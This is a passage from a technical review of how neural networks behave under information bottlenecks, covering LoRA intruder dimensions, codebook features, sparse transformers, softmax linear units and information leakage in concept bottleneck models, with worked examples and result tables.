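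These results don't prove that the update only selects existing abilities. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Training might also build new skills gradually from the model's early successes. Even then, the update would work by changing how billions of frozen weights are used. To find out how many dimensions the computation needs, researchers would have to constrain those weights or the activations, not just the update.

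### Same scores, different weights

A low-rank update can also match full fine-tuning on a task while changing the network differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 78.8 percent with full fine-tuning and 78.6 percent with rank-8 LoRA. They then compared the singular vectors of the weights before and after training, and found that the two methods had changed them differently.

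Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors. LoRA often added "intruder dimensions", which are singular vectors with large singular values but little similarity to any of the original ones. A new vector can have little similarity to each original vector even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly over all the original ones has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

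LoRA usually damaged a model's original abilities less than full fine-tuning did, but at high learning rates it damaged them more. When RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, LoRA also preserved performance on earlier tasks less well. Across training runs on one task, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the task.

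To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the largest one in each matrix. Halving it had these effects:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in task accuracy (%) | Reduction in forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa, logical entailment | 1 | −2.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6 | 40.4 |
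| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, programming | 16 | −0.6 | 24.4 |

Scaling down original singular vectors of similar size increased forgetting instead, which is good evidence that the intruders caused the forgetting. But the third row shows that an intruder can also contribute to the new task.

These results don't conflict with *LoRA Without Regret*, which compared how well the methods learned new tasks, not how they changed the weights or what the models forgot. A later paper, *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), supports the finding and helps explain it. It uses the singular values of the original matrix to calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder. When one layer had an intruder and another didn't, the threshold ranked the two correctly 89 percent of the time on average. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over so many directions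 that it stays far below the threshold.

LoRA does not always produce intruders, however. At rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found them in 91 percent of the layers of a Mistral model but in none of an OLMo 2 model's. Limiting the update's strength in each layer reduced forgetting by 62 percent in the most fragile model, with no loss of accuracy on the new task. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that ranks from 1 to 32 caused nearly the same forgetting when the tasks relied on sufficiently different directions. How well a low-rank update preserves the original model therefore depends on the update's strength and direction as well as its rank.

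## What happens when layers must communicate in discrete codes?

A low-rank bottleneck limits how many directions a layer's signal can use, but the signal can still take any value along each of them. With a discrete-code bottleneck, the layer can pass on only a few entries from a fixed list. Language models can still predict text fairly well under this constraint, but only after retraining. Discrete codes are therefore a good test of how much a small performance loss depends on the model adapting to the bottleneck.

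### How a codebook works

Tamkin and colleagues call their method codebook features. Each constrained part of the network gets a codebook, which is a list of C vectors called codes. For every token, the computer compares the part's activation vector a with each code c using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes.

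Suppose a layer has two dimensions and four codes, (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and k is 2. For the activation (4, 1), the cosine similarities to the codes are 0.97, 0.86, 0.24 and −0.51, so the layer adds the two most similar codes and passes on (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). The activation (8, 2) points the same way and gives the same output, as do many activations that point in slightly different directions. The layer has at most six possible outputs, because there are six ways to choose two of the four codes. A code is either present or absent, which makes codebooks stricter than the GPT-4 autoencoder described earlier, whose latents each had a continuous strength.

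Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss. A tiny change in the codebook's input, a, usually leaves the same codes chosen, so the slope is zero and the earlier layers learn nothing. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which calculates the slopes for earlier layers as if the codebook had passed its input through unchanged. Only the chosen codes receive updates.

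Training minimizes the sum of the ordinary next-token loss and a second loss, the mean squared difference between the activation and the codes that replace it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the second loss the codes can keep growing and make training unstable. The second loss adjusts only the codes, because Tamkin and colleagues found that letting it change the network damaged the network's abilities. Any adaptation by the network therefore comes from the next-token loss.

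### Counting the bits

If a codebook selects k of its C codes for each token and their order doesn't matter, it has "C choose k" possible outputs and can transmit at most log₂(C choose k) bits per token. With 10,000 codes and k = 8, there are about 10³²/8!, or 2.5 × 10²⁷, possible outputs, so the limit is about 91 bits per token.

| Signal | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
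| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 dimensions at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 dimensions at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues trained has 16 attention heads in each layer, and each head has its own codebook. With eight codes, each head can pass on 91 bits per token, so a layer can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, an 11-fold cut from 16,384. Comparing 16,384 bits with 91 would give a 180-fold cut, but the 91 bits are for only one head.

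Over 24 layers, this adds up to almost 35,000 bits per token. The model reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and each token carries at most 16 bits because the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. In principle, the codes chosen at a single position could encode the whole preceding text twice. No trained network would use such an encoding, but with this much capacity, the constraint is probably hard mainly because the model must build every signal from the same fixed vectors, not because it has too few bits.

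Neither ordinary layers nor codebook layers use their full capacity. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of an ordinary layer's activations, an estimate of the information they carry, rises with the length of the preceding text and then levels off. In one small model, the first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 codes. Those 11 codes can carry at most 3.5 bits, compared with 14 for the full codebook.

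The position of the codebooks matters as much as their capacity. A codebook restricts what one head or MLP block adds to the residual stream, but it does not quantize the stream, which still carries the current token's original vector and the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Tamkin and colleagues left the stream intact because deep networks are hard to train without it.

Many of their models have codebooks only on the attention heads, which leaves the MLP blocks unconstrained. Attention is the only route between positions, so any information a position receives from the rest of the text must still pass through the codes. The MLP blocks can then process that information as densely as before. A small performance loss in such a model is therefore evidence about communication between tokens, but little evidence about the rest of the computation.

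### Tracking a hidden state

Tamkin and colleagues first tried the method on a task whose structure they knew. A finite-state machine with 100 states moves at each step to one of ten allowed next states, chosen at random. Each state has a two-digit name, and a four-layer transformer must predict the next digit. The researchers also let the model generate its own sequences and counted how many of the transitions were valid. If it picked states at random, about 10 percent would be.

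| Parts with codebooks | Codes per codebook (k) | Loss (nats) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.77 |
| Attention | 1 | 1.18 | 96.39 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.53 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.82 |

The model they chose to interpret (third row) has a loss only 8 percent higher than the original model's, but it makes invalid transitions 11 times as often.

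The loss floor explains part of this mismatch. Even a perfect model can't predict which of the ten successors comes next, so its loss is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, per state, which is 1.151 nats per digit. The original model's loss is 0.028 nats above that floor and the codebook model's is 0.118 nats above, at least four times as far.

Errors also seem to build up as the model generates text. A loss of 0.118 nats per digit above the floor implies that, on real sequences, the model gave valid successors at least 79 percent (e^(−0.236)) of the probability on average. In the sequences it generated, only 64 percent of transitions were valid.

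The codes are easy to interpret. In the last three MLP layers, some codes respond to a single state, and others respond to a state plus the digit that follows it. There are 686 combinations of state and digit but only 128 neurons in a layer, so each combination could not have its own neuron. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons.

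To test whether the model uses these codes, the researchers replaced its MLP codes for one state with those for another as it processed the first state, then let the rest of the network run. On average over 500 random transitions, the predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state's successors. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit worked even better. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had much less effect, so the information seems to be spread over several MLP layers.

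These swaps are strong evidence about how the codebook model tracks states, but weaker evidence about the original model. The original avoids most of the codebook model's mistakes, so it must keep track of something the codebook model loses. This loss may happen because different states often share a code in the later layers, especially states with similar successors, and a layer that reads only the shared code can't tell them apart.

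### Wikipedia text

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues further trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The capacities below are for one token in one layer. Those for k = 64 are based on an assumed codebook size of 10,000, the default.

| Model | Capacity of the codebooks (bits) | Loss (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.52 |
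| Attention, k = 64 | 8,880 | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| MLP in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 8,880 | 2.57 | 48.46 |
| 160 million, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.75 |
| Attention, k = 8 | 1,456 | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| MLP, k = 100 | 804 | 3.03 | 42.47 |

The model that Tamkin and colleagues analyzed has attention codebooks with k = 8. Its loss is 0.33 nats above that of the unconstrained model and slightly above that of the 160-million-parameter model they also trained. By this measure, adding the codebooks hurts performance about as much as removing three fifths of the parameters. Tamkin and colleagues call the performance strong, but the loss they report for the smaller model shows how large the drop is.

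The loss falls as capacity rises, wherever the codebooks are placed. In the grouped version, the researchers split each MLP output into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own codebook. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because they also used a learning rate ten times as high for those codes, which raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percent. The two best codebook models can transmit more than twice as many bits as a 1,024-dimensional vector at 4 bits per dimension, so they are no longer extreme information bottlenecks.

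A one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, shows how the choice of baseline can hide a drop in performance. With attention codebooks and k = 8, its loss was 1.66 nats, lower than the 1.82 of the pretrained model it started from. But the pretrained model reached 1.57 with further training and no codebooks, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09 nats. MLP codebooks with k = 100 did not measurably raise the loss.

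Some codes in these language models have clear effects. When the researchers switched on codes associated with football while the WikiText model was writing, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 to 95 percent. But in a summary of the project, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at first glance.

### How much of the low cost is adaptation?

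The best evidence comes from an ablation in which Tamkin and colleagues trained the codebooks but froze the rest of the network. All the constrained models in this table have codebooks only on their attention heads. The figures are the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the two text collections and the percentage of valid transitions for the state machine.

| Task | No codebooks | Codes and network trained | Codes trained, network frozen | Frozen, reconstruction loss only | Trained from random weights |
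|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 59.27 | 57.91 | 47.08 | 51.73 | 55.67 |
| State machine | 96.77 | 96.39 | 58.48 | 43.44 | 52.35 |
| WikiText-103 | 50.52 | 46.16 | 31.22 | 28.35 | 38.53 |

On the state machine, the frozen network lost 38 points, and retraining recovered all but 0.4 of them. On WikiText, the frozen network lost 19 points, and retraining recovered about three quarters of them. The performance loss from the constraint therefore looks small mostly because the network adapts during retraining.

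The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers did not tune each variant thoroughly. On TinyStories, the frozen network did better when the codes were trained only to reconstruct activations than when they were trained to predict text. Training directly for prediction should do at least as well with the right settings, so a better-tuned frozen network would probably lose less. Ordinary fine-tuning without codebooks also raised the TinyStories model's accuracy from 56.22 to 59.27 percent, so up to 3 of the 11 points between the frozen and retrained versions may come from the extra training rather than the codes. The gaps on the other two tasks are much larger, and closing them would take a lot of tuning.

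The frozen networks' failure counts against the idea that their layers already communicated through a few on-or-off signals that this method could find, but it doesn't rule out intrinsic sparsity in general. A network could use a few directions at a time but depend on the exact strength of each, which codebooks discard. Errors from hundreds of codebooks can also accumulate, whereas the GPT-4 autoencoder replaced the activations at only one point in the network. Even with a single code per head, the frozen state-machine model made valid transitions 58 percent of the time, far more often than chance.

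The last column suggests that the retrained state-machine network succeeded partly by using something it had learned before the codebooks were added. When the network instead started from random weights with the codebooks in place, it did worse than even the frozen network. The starting point mattered much less on TinyStories, perhaps because a one-layer model has learned less that retraining could reuse.

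These results show two of the three signs of rerouting described earlier, but the study did not test for the third, that different parts of the network perform the task after retraining. The later layers may instead have learned to use a rougher version of the same signals. Retraining with discrete codes might also bring benefits that offset some of the damage. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) report in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* that discrete communication between a network's components substantially improved systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements.

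Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning means they are interpreting a new network. In their summary, they suggest that the computation of language models may be sparse and discrete "given the right architecture and training setup," and the ablations support this claim only with that condition.

Researchers can also learn discrete codes without changing the model. Garg, Yu and Sajjad (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a codebook to translate a lower layer's activations into a higher layer's. People shown visualizations of the resulting concepts could work out the model's predictions 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a clustering method. This approach avoids the problem of explaining a different network, but such scores measure how informative the concepts are to people, not how well the model would work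 if it had to rely on the codes.

### Later models built to be sparse

Later language models designed to be interpretable have mostly kept the sparsity of codebooks but given up the discreteness. Three examples, all trained from scratch, let the strength of each active unit vary continuously. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) sets all but the 64 largest values in a layer's output to zero. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) makes the input to every MLP block a combination of a few directions from a large fixed set. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active on any token.

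| Model | Left unconstrained | Cost compared with a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and colleagues, 24 layers | The last two layers | 0.22 to 0.24 nats |
| Mack and colleagues, 0.2 and 1.3 billion parameters | Attention | 9.4 and 6.7 times as many training tokens for about the same loss |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 5 layers | Attention | 8 times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |

Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that their constraint materially harms performance, although they conclude that it does not. At both widths they tested, the 24-layer sparse model predicted text less well than a dense model with only 8 layers. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score about 25 percent, the larger sparse model scored 33 percent and its dense counterpart scored 64 percent. However, the smaller sparse model slightly beat its dense counterpart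 at predicting the last word of a passage.

Mack and colleagues' bottlenecked models matched or beat dense ones on several benchmarks, and they argue from this that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on ability. However, they stopped training the dense models early, when the losses were about equal. The larger dense model was trained on 3 billion tokens and the sparse, bottlenecked one on 20 billion, so we can't tell how much better the dense model would have become with the same data. Since each token also takes longer to process, they estimate that the sparse model needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level. They also tried the bottleneck on attention, where the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret.

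Weight-sparse models take even more compute to train. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that the models of Gao and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense training. The sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that such models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

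Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic about the price of sparsity. They trained 35 small models on TinyStories and fitted the formula

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons active at once. By this formula, a model can go from 64 active neurons to 8 with no rise in loss if it has 2.3 times as many neurons to choose from. The formula has no floor, though, and it describes five-layer models of children's stories, so it may not hold for large language models.

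In another experiment, researchers trained a dense MLP block to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse neurons. A sparse computation and a dense one can produce much the same outputs, so we can't tell from a similar loss which of them a network contains.

Some recent designs are closer to true discreteness. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer whose attention heads each copy one number from one position and whose MLP units each combine two numbers. The connections between the numbers are discrete, although the numbers themselves are continuous, and the researchers could convert trained networks into short Python programs. They tested this only on small algorithmic tasks.

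Models that predict discrete "concepts" are much less constrained than codebook models. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that groups neighbouring tokens and predicts which codes will represent the next group. In the related model from the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), the middle layers pass on a weighted mixture of codes, which can vary continuously, and the final layers also receive the ordinary token-level activations. Good performance in such a model therefore doesn't show that a language model can work through discrete codes alone.

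Several of these methods introduce the constraint gradually. Takahashi and colleagues phased in sparsity over the first fifth of training and found that this greatly improved convergence. Gao and colleagues also tightened their limit on the weights during training. In *Weights to Code*, the networks learned to solve their tasks before their wiring had become fully discrete. These results, together with the poor results of codebook networks trained from random weights, suggest that good constrained solutions often exist but are hard to find when the constraint applies from the start. Dense training may help a network reach a sparse or discrete solution that dense training alone would not produce.

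## How does information get past a bottleneck?

Codebook models leave the residual stream unquantized, which gives information an obvious route around the codes. Information can also travel through the constrained part itself, in small differences that the bottleneck's description ignores. Both kinds of leakage make a bottleneck seem to hurt performance less than it would if it blocked that information. Softmax linear units give an idea of the size of this effect, because researchers measured performance before and after a change that probably let information leak.

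### Softmax linear units

In an ordinary MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives neuron i a share equal to e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)), so the shares add up to 1. The neuron's output is its input times its share. Elhage and colleagues give these rounded examples:

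SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) ≈ (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

This function passes a signal on one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a signal spread over four neurons to a quarter of its size. Superposition relies on spreading features across neurons, so the function should encourage a network to give each feature its own neuron.

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, a standard normalization step, after the SoLU closed the gap. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, models with both performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

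The reason may lie in what LayerNorm does. It subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by the standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and shift, which don't matter here.) If every entry of the vector doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, and the output stays the same. The softmax denominator, Z, is a single positive number that divides every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

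LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ / Z) = LN(x · eˣ)

That denominator was what shrank the spread-out signals. The table follows three inputs through both steps:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

SoLU makes the spread-out signal in the second row about a tenth as large as the signal in the first, but after LayerNorm the two vectors have the same length. In the third row, where both signals are present, the exponential remains after the cancellation. The strong neuron therefore still dominates the weak pair, which now differ from the silent neuron by only 0.03 instead of 2. So spread-out features can get through, but mainly when no single neuron is strongly active.

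Elhage and colleagues read the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance returned once the network could use superposition again. But they had added LayerNorm to fix problems with activation scale and training, and some of the recovery may have come from those fixes. The 30 to 50 percent is therefore an upper estimate of the leak's contribution.

Networks can sometimes do without LayerNorm. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced every LayerNorm in the smallest GPT-2 model with a fixed scaling while training the model further, and the loss rose by only about 0.05 nats. The earlier scaling law predicts about the same rise from shrinking a model of this size by a fifth. GPT-2's LayerNorms act on the residual stream, not the neurons' outputs, so we can't infer from this result how much SoLU models would lose without theirs.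 The further training also let the model adapt to the change, so the original GPT-2 may still have relied on LayerNorm.

### What the neuron ratings missed

To find out whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, some of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one.

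In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35 percent without SoLU and about 60 percent with it. At 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons per model, a 9-point gap is about one standard error, so the largest model may not have benefited. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, which suggests that SoLU was responsible for only part of the gain.

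These ratings cover only the strongest activations, but the derivation above suggests that leaked features would appear among the weak ones. One of the researchers looked for them in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples, taken before and after LayerNorm, by whether they fitted that description. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be about something else. This is what the leak would produce, although the check was informal, covered a single neuron, and was done by someone who knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after.

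The researchers later became more pessimistic about the ratings. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU is such a design, so its neurons could get good ratings while their weak activations carried much of what the model needed.

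### Concept bottleneck models

In SoLU models, people have to guess what each neuron means. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues formalized in 2020, has the meanings fixed in advance. One part of the network, g, turns an input x into scores ĉ for a list of named concepts. A second part, f, predicts the label ŷ from those scores:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

A person can look at the scores, correct a wrong one and let f predict again. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

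Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the main ways to train such a model. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and teaches f to predict the label from the true concepts, without either part affecting the other. Joint training minimizes a single sum:

λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the task)

The second term favours any score that helps f, whatever that score is supposed to mean. The scores are usually soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1, so they can carry a lot of extra information.

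Suppose a collection contains eight equally common bird species. Each combination of wing colour and beak length fits two species, which differ only in leg colour. The concept list includes "black wings" and "long beak" but nothing about legs. Even the best possible predictor, given only the true concept values, would be right 50 percent of the time, because two species fit each combination equally well.

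Joint training could produce the following scores for "black wings":

| | Yellow legs | Red legs |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Other wings | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When rounded, these scores give the correct wing colour every time. A person would read 0.7 as slight doubt about the wing colour, but f uses it as a signal for red legs, and the model names all eight species correctly.

The problem appears when a person intervenes by replacing every score with its true value, 1 or 0, because this removes the information about leg colour. The part of the model that reads the scores treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, so it classifies every bird as if it had yellow legs. Correcting the scores therefore lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

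Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about metastases too.

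Leakage can appear even when the list of concepts is complete. In one experiment, the label was "concept 1 or concept 2", so the true concepts determined it completely. With a very low weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), the scores for concept 1 followed the label more closely than they followed concept 1. Leakage was lower with λ = 1 but did not disappear, even though the model's concept accuracy was essentially the same as that of a model without leakage.

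Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary test scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on 3dshapes, a set of simple rendered images, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. In the bird example, leakage is 50 percentage points. But the measure is always zero when the true concepts determine the label, as in the "concept 1 or concept 2" experiment, because the best predictor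 is then 100 percent accurate and no model can exceed that.

Measures based on information avoid that ceiling. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the scores reveal about the label y to someone who already knows the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the bird example, someone who knows the true concepts is still unsure between two species, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The scores remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. In practice, researchers have to estimate both entropies by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together. The choice of classifier affected the results, and a few leakage estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be.

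Parisini and colleagues measure the leakage in each concept separately. Their concepts-task score is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The true wing colour provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight species, while the wing score provides 2. The leakage for that concept is therefore 1/3, and the average over both concepts is 1/6. A companion score measures how much more information the concept scores contain about each other than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost to leakage under full intervention. The concepts-task score could miss information that f can recover only by combining several concept scores, but the conditional measure would include it.

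Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, test whether a model's concept scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves. They rank the concepts by how closely the true values correlate with the label, then try to predict the label from the least relevant ones. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the scores must contain other information. The researchers applied this and other tests to models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model instead of from human annotations, and found that accurately predicted concepts did not reliably do well on the other tests.

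### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows directly from how these models are trained. The training objective requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't limit what else the score can contain. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

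To test this, they measured how much the scores revealed about properties not on the concept list. On Shapes3D, another set of rendered scenes, the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 21 percent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. For a network with no concept training, the figure was 43 percent. Concept training filtered out some of this irrelevant information, but far from all of it.

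There are two main ways to limit the information that gets past the bottleneck. One is to use hard scores, which means rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the bird example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the information about leg colour is lost. Makonnen and colleagues note that earlier work found some leakage even through hard scores, though less. For example, a network could learn to give wrong concept values for some inputs if the pattern of errors helped to predict the label. The other way is independent training, which doesn't favour such errors.

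The other remedy limits the information in soft scores. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty proportional to

Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the raw score for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation among images with the same concept value increases the penalty. They also add random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences. The table compares task accuracy, in percent, for the two remedies. The hard version is one that predicts the concepts in sequence.

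| Dataset | No concept training | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Hard scores | Strictest information limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

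In the first two rows, the researchers chose concepts that contain little information about the object's shape. The ordinary concept bottleneck was still almost perfectly accurate, so about three quarters of its accuracy on MPI3D depended on information that the concepts did not provide. Someone who saw only the 99.9 percent accuracy might conclude that the concepts were enough for the task, although they were nearly useless for it.

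The remedies reduced performance much less on the other datasets, where the concepts are more informative, but the information limit also removed less unlisted information there. On CIFAR-10, the strictest version lowered the measured share of such information only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. A mild limit can also leave a large leak, since the mildest version still reached 92.7 percent on MPI3D.

Putting more weight on the concepts during joint training is a weaker remedy for leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as this weight, λ, rose, but levelled off above zero. When λ was about 10 or more, models often learned the task badly or began to leak more.

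### Why random concepts work

Many newer models avoid human annotations by using a pretrained vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. Every score is therefore a linear function of the image vector, whether or not the phrase is relevant to the image.

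Suppose that image vectors have two dimensions and that an image shows a cat whenever its first coordinate, z₁, is positive. Two irrelevant phrases, "teapot" and "invoice", have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the scores are

teapot = z₁ + z₂,  invoice = z₁ − z₂

The "teapot" and "invoice" scores add up to 2z₁, so the model can identify every cat by checking whether their sum is positive. More generally, if the image vectors have d dimensions, the scores for d phrases with linearly independent vectors are enough to reconstruct the whole image vector. A linear classifier that reads those scores can therefore do anything that one reading the original vector could.

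Fewer phrases can be enough in practice. Random measurements roughly preserve the distances between points, so classes that are far apart usually stay apart. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, they remain linearly separable with high probability once the number of random concepts is proportional to d. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, which used 512-dimensional image vectors, 64 phrases drawn at random from a dictionary gave about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for a classifier that used the image vectors directly.

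Their proposed remedy arranges the classes in a tree. The model first chooses between broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, then makes finer distinctions, and each decision has its own small set of concepts. Random concepts would have to separate the classes at every decision, so the tree needs many more of them. With 60 concepts in total, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| | Single list of concepts | Tree |
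|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with random concepts (%) | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| Accuracy with meaningful concepts (%) | 90.9 to 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Concepts used for each class, on average | about 57 | 7 |

With a single list, choosing meaningful concepts improved accuracy by only about 2 points. In one example, such a model used "side doors" and "vehicle body paint" to recognize a cat. Meaningful concepts helped more in the tree, but random concepts still gave 76.5 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, random concepts in the tree gave 64.9 percent, only 6 points less than meaningful ones.

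Comparing a concept list with a random list of the same length is a useful check because it needs no annotations. If the two perform about equally well, the model's accuracy is evidence about the image vectors it started with, not about the concepts.

### The case for leaving a leak

All the remedies above reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and real lists almost always are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is therefore necessary. A model that predicts only from the listed concepts can be no more accurate than those concepts allow, and few people would use an inaccurate model just because it was easy to explain.

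His alternative is "benign" leakage, in which a model keeps the unlisted information it needs but stores it apart from the listed concepts. An intervention then changes the concept and leaves the rest unchanged. To encourage this, he adds the task loss with every listed concept set to its true value to the training objective. This teaches the model to make good use of corrections.

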